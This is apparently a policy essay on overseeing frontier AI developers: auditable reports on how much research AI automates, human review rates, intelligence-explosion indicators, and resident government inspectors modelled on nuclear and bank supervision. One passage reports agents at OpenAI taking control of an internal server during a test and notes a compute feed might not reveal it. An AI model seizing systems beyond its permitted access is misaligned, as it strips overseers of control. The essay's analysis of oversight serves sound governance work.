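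Companies would report figures that an auditor can check, especially the share of compute that AI systems use for autonomous work in each area of research. They could add their own estimates of the hours of human work the systems replaced. They would also report the share of the systems' output that a person examined.

A review rate alone doesn't show how thorough the reviews are. If agents make 100,000 changes to a company's code in a week, reviewing 2% of them (2,000 changes) at 15 minutes each would take about 12 full-time reviewers. Three reviewers could reach the same 2% by spending under four minutes on each change. ARI therefore also wants regulators to ask whether reviewers have the time and information to judge the work, and whether they can stop it before it enters the company's systems.

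Deciding when a change is "material" would be difficult. Anthropic reported that the share of research and development work its systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If the rise was steady, it was about five percentage points a month, or 15 between quarterly reports, and no single day would have clearly started the four-day deadline. A fixed trigger, such as every rise of five points, would avoid disputes about when the deadline began, if companies measured the share in the same way.

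To make honesty less risky, ARI also proposes protecting companies that correct their own errors in good faith and barring penalties for a truthful disclosure alone. The detailed filings would stay confidential, with public summaries only of safety, testing and oversight. That seems reasonable, since figures on how a company uses its compute would reveal its research plans to competitors.

### What 22 researchers asked for

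On 28 September 2026 Chan and colleagues called for similar reports. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jack Clark. Their call is notable because people who run the research are asking governments to look at it more closely. Stan reported that the authors wrote in a personal capacity, so their companies have not necessarily endorsed the proposals.

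They worry about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI research, the research produces better systems, and years of progress take months or less. Whether this can happen depends partly on the returns to research effort, which they call *r*. Research usually gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, while better AI adds more research labour. Once AI has fully automated AI research, progress slows if *r* is below 1, stays steady if *r* equals 1, and accelerates if *r* is above 1.

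Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else held progress back, the pace would increase tenfold within about 18 months. A quarterly report would then cover two and a half years of progress at today's pace, and more than a month's worth could occur within even ARI's deadline of four business days. Reporting rules that suit 2026 could therefore become far too slow quite suddenly.

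The estimates rest on limited data and simplified assumptions, as the paper acknowledges. Experiments may need more compute than companies have, some tasks may resist automation, and long training runs could slow the whole process. The paper asks for data that would help settle these questions, and governments would not need all of it equally fast:

| What companies would report | What it would help to show | Reasonable frequency |
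|---|---|---|
| How they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems | Whether an explosion is likely | Quarterly |
| The share of research that AI produces, and gains in the efficiency of algorithms | Whether one has begun | Monthly, or faster if the figures rise quickly |
| Where AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions, and who oversees it | Whether people remain in control | Quarterly, and before major changes |
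| Incidents involving internal systems | Whether controls have failed | Within hours or days |

The paper does not propose the frequencies in the last column, which are a judgement about how quickly each figure is likely to change.

More data may not end the disagreement. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that experts who expect different outcomes also make different assumptions about how AI research works. One expert could interpret a rise in automation as the start of a rapid acceleration in AI progress, while another could interpret the same rise as the last gain before progress gets harder. CSET still considers better indicators valuable, and a government can notice that human review is falling or incidents are increasing even if experts disagree on a forecast.

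### Inspectors on site

Chan and colleagues also suggest that independent auditors or supervisors work inside some AI companies, and ARI wants standing teams of government examiners modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. Both proposals go beyond reporting, because the outsiders would look for information themselves.

Nuclear power is the usual example. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally stations at least two resident inspectors at each American plant. They walk the site, watch operators at work, read maintenance records and attend meetings. If a reading in the plant's monitoring data seems odd, they can check it in person.

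A data feed has some advantages over an inspector because it runs at night, covers thousands of agents at once and collects answers to the same questions from every company. But it contains only what somebody decided in advance to measure, while an inspector can notice that engineers are worried about something the reporting forms don't cover.

When OpenAI's staff found on 5 July that agents had taken control of an internal server, an inspector on site could have told the government the same day. A feed of compute use might have shown nothing unusual, because the test was supposed to be running. However, to stop OpenAI from resuming tests two days later, an inspector would have needed the expertise to disagree with its staff and the authority to make the company wait.

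AI companies are also harder to inspect than nuclear plants. A nuclear plant stays in one place and changes slowly, and its inspectors know from decades of experience which readings are dangerous. An AI developer's work is spread across data centres and laptops, and its systems can change every day. Inspectors would need automated tools and access to internal logs, so in practice they would depend on a data feed as well.

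Companies worry that this access could expose unreleased models, research plans and security flaws to inspectors, and to anyone who stole an inspector's login. Kwon and Casper warn that internal models may be prime targets for foreign intelligence services. Inspectors could do much of their work on the company's own machines, without copying weights or taking documents home. This would reduce the risk of leaks but leave the company in control of the tools, so inspectors would need a way to test whether the logs were complete.

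Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could use badly designed powers to slow every company except one it favoured. Inspectors who know all the companies' plans would make such favouritism easier. Clear legal limits and court review would help. ARI would let an emergency order lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

Critics also fear capture, in which inspectors come to see things as the company does. Inspectors who share an office with engineers may hesitate to accuse them of carelessness, especially if they hope to work for the company later. The NRC has limited each inspector's stay at one plant to seven years. ARI proposes regular rotation, restrictions on moving between examiners and developers, and a central fund to pay private auditors so that they do not depend directly on the companies they examine. Strict limits on later employment could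 make inspectors hard to recruit, because there are few frontier developers and few people qualified to inspect them.

Inspectors can help a regulator learn of a problem sooner, but the regulator may still take too long to respond, as has happened in bank supervision. The Federal Reserve's own review of Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, found that supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it collapsed.

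Companies have started to experiment with voluntary versions. In November, Zvi (2026) mentioned OpenAI's new "somewhat embedded evaluators" in *AI #195*. Such arrangements could show what access outsiders need before lawmakers write it into law. But a company that invites evaluators can also restrict what they examine, as OpenAI did with METR and Redwood Research.
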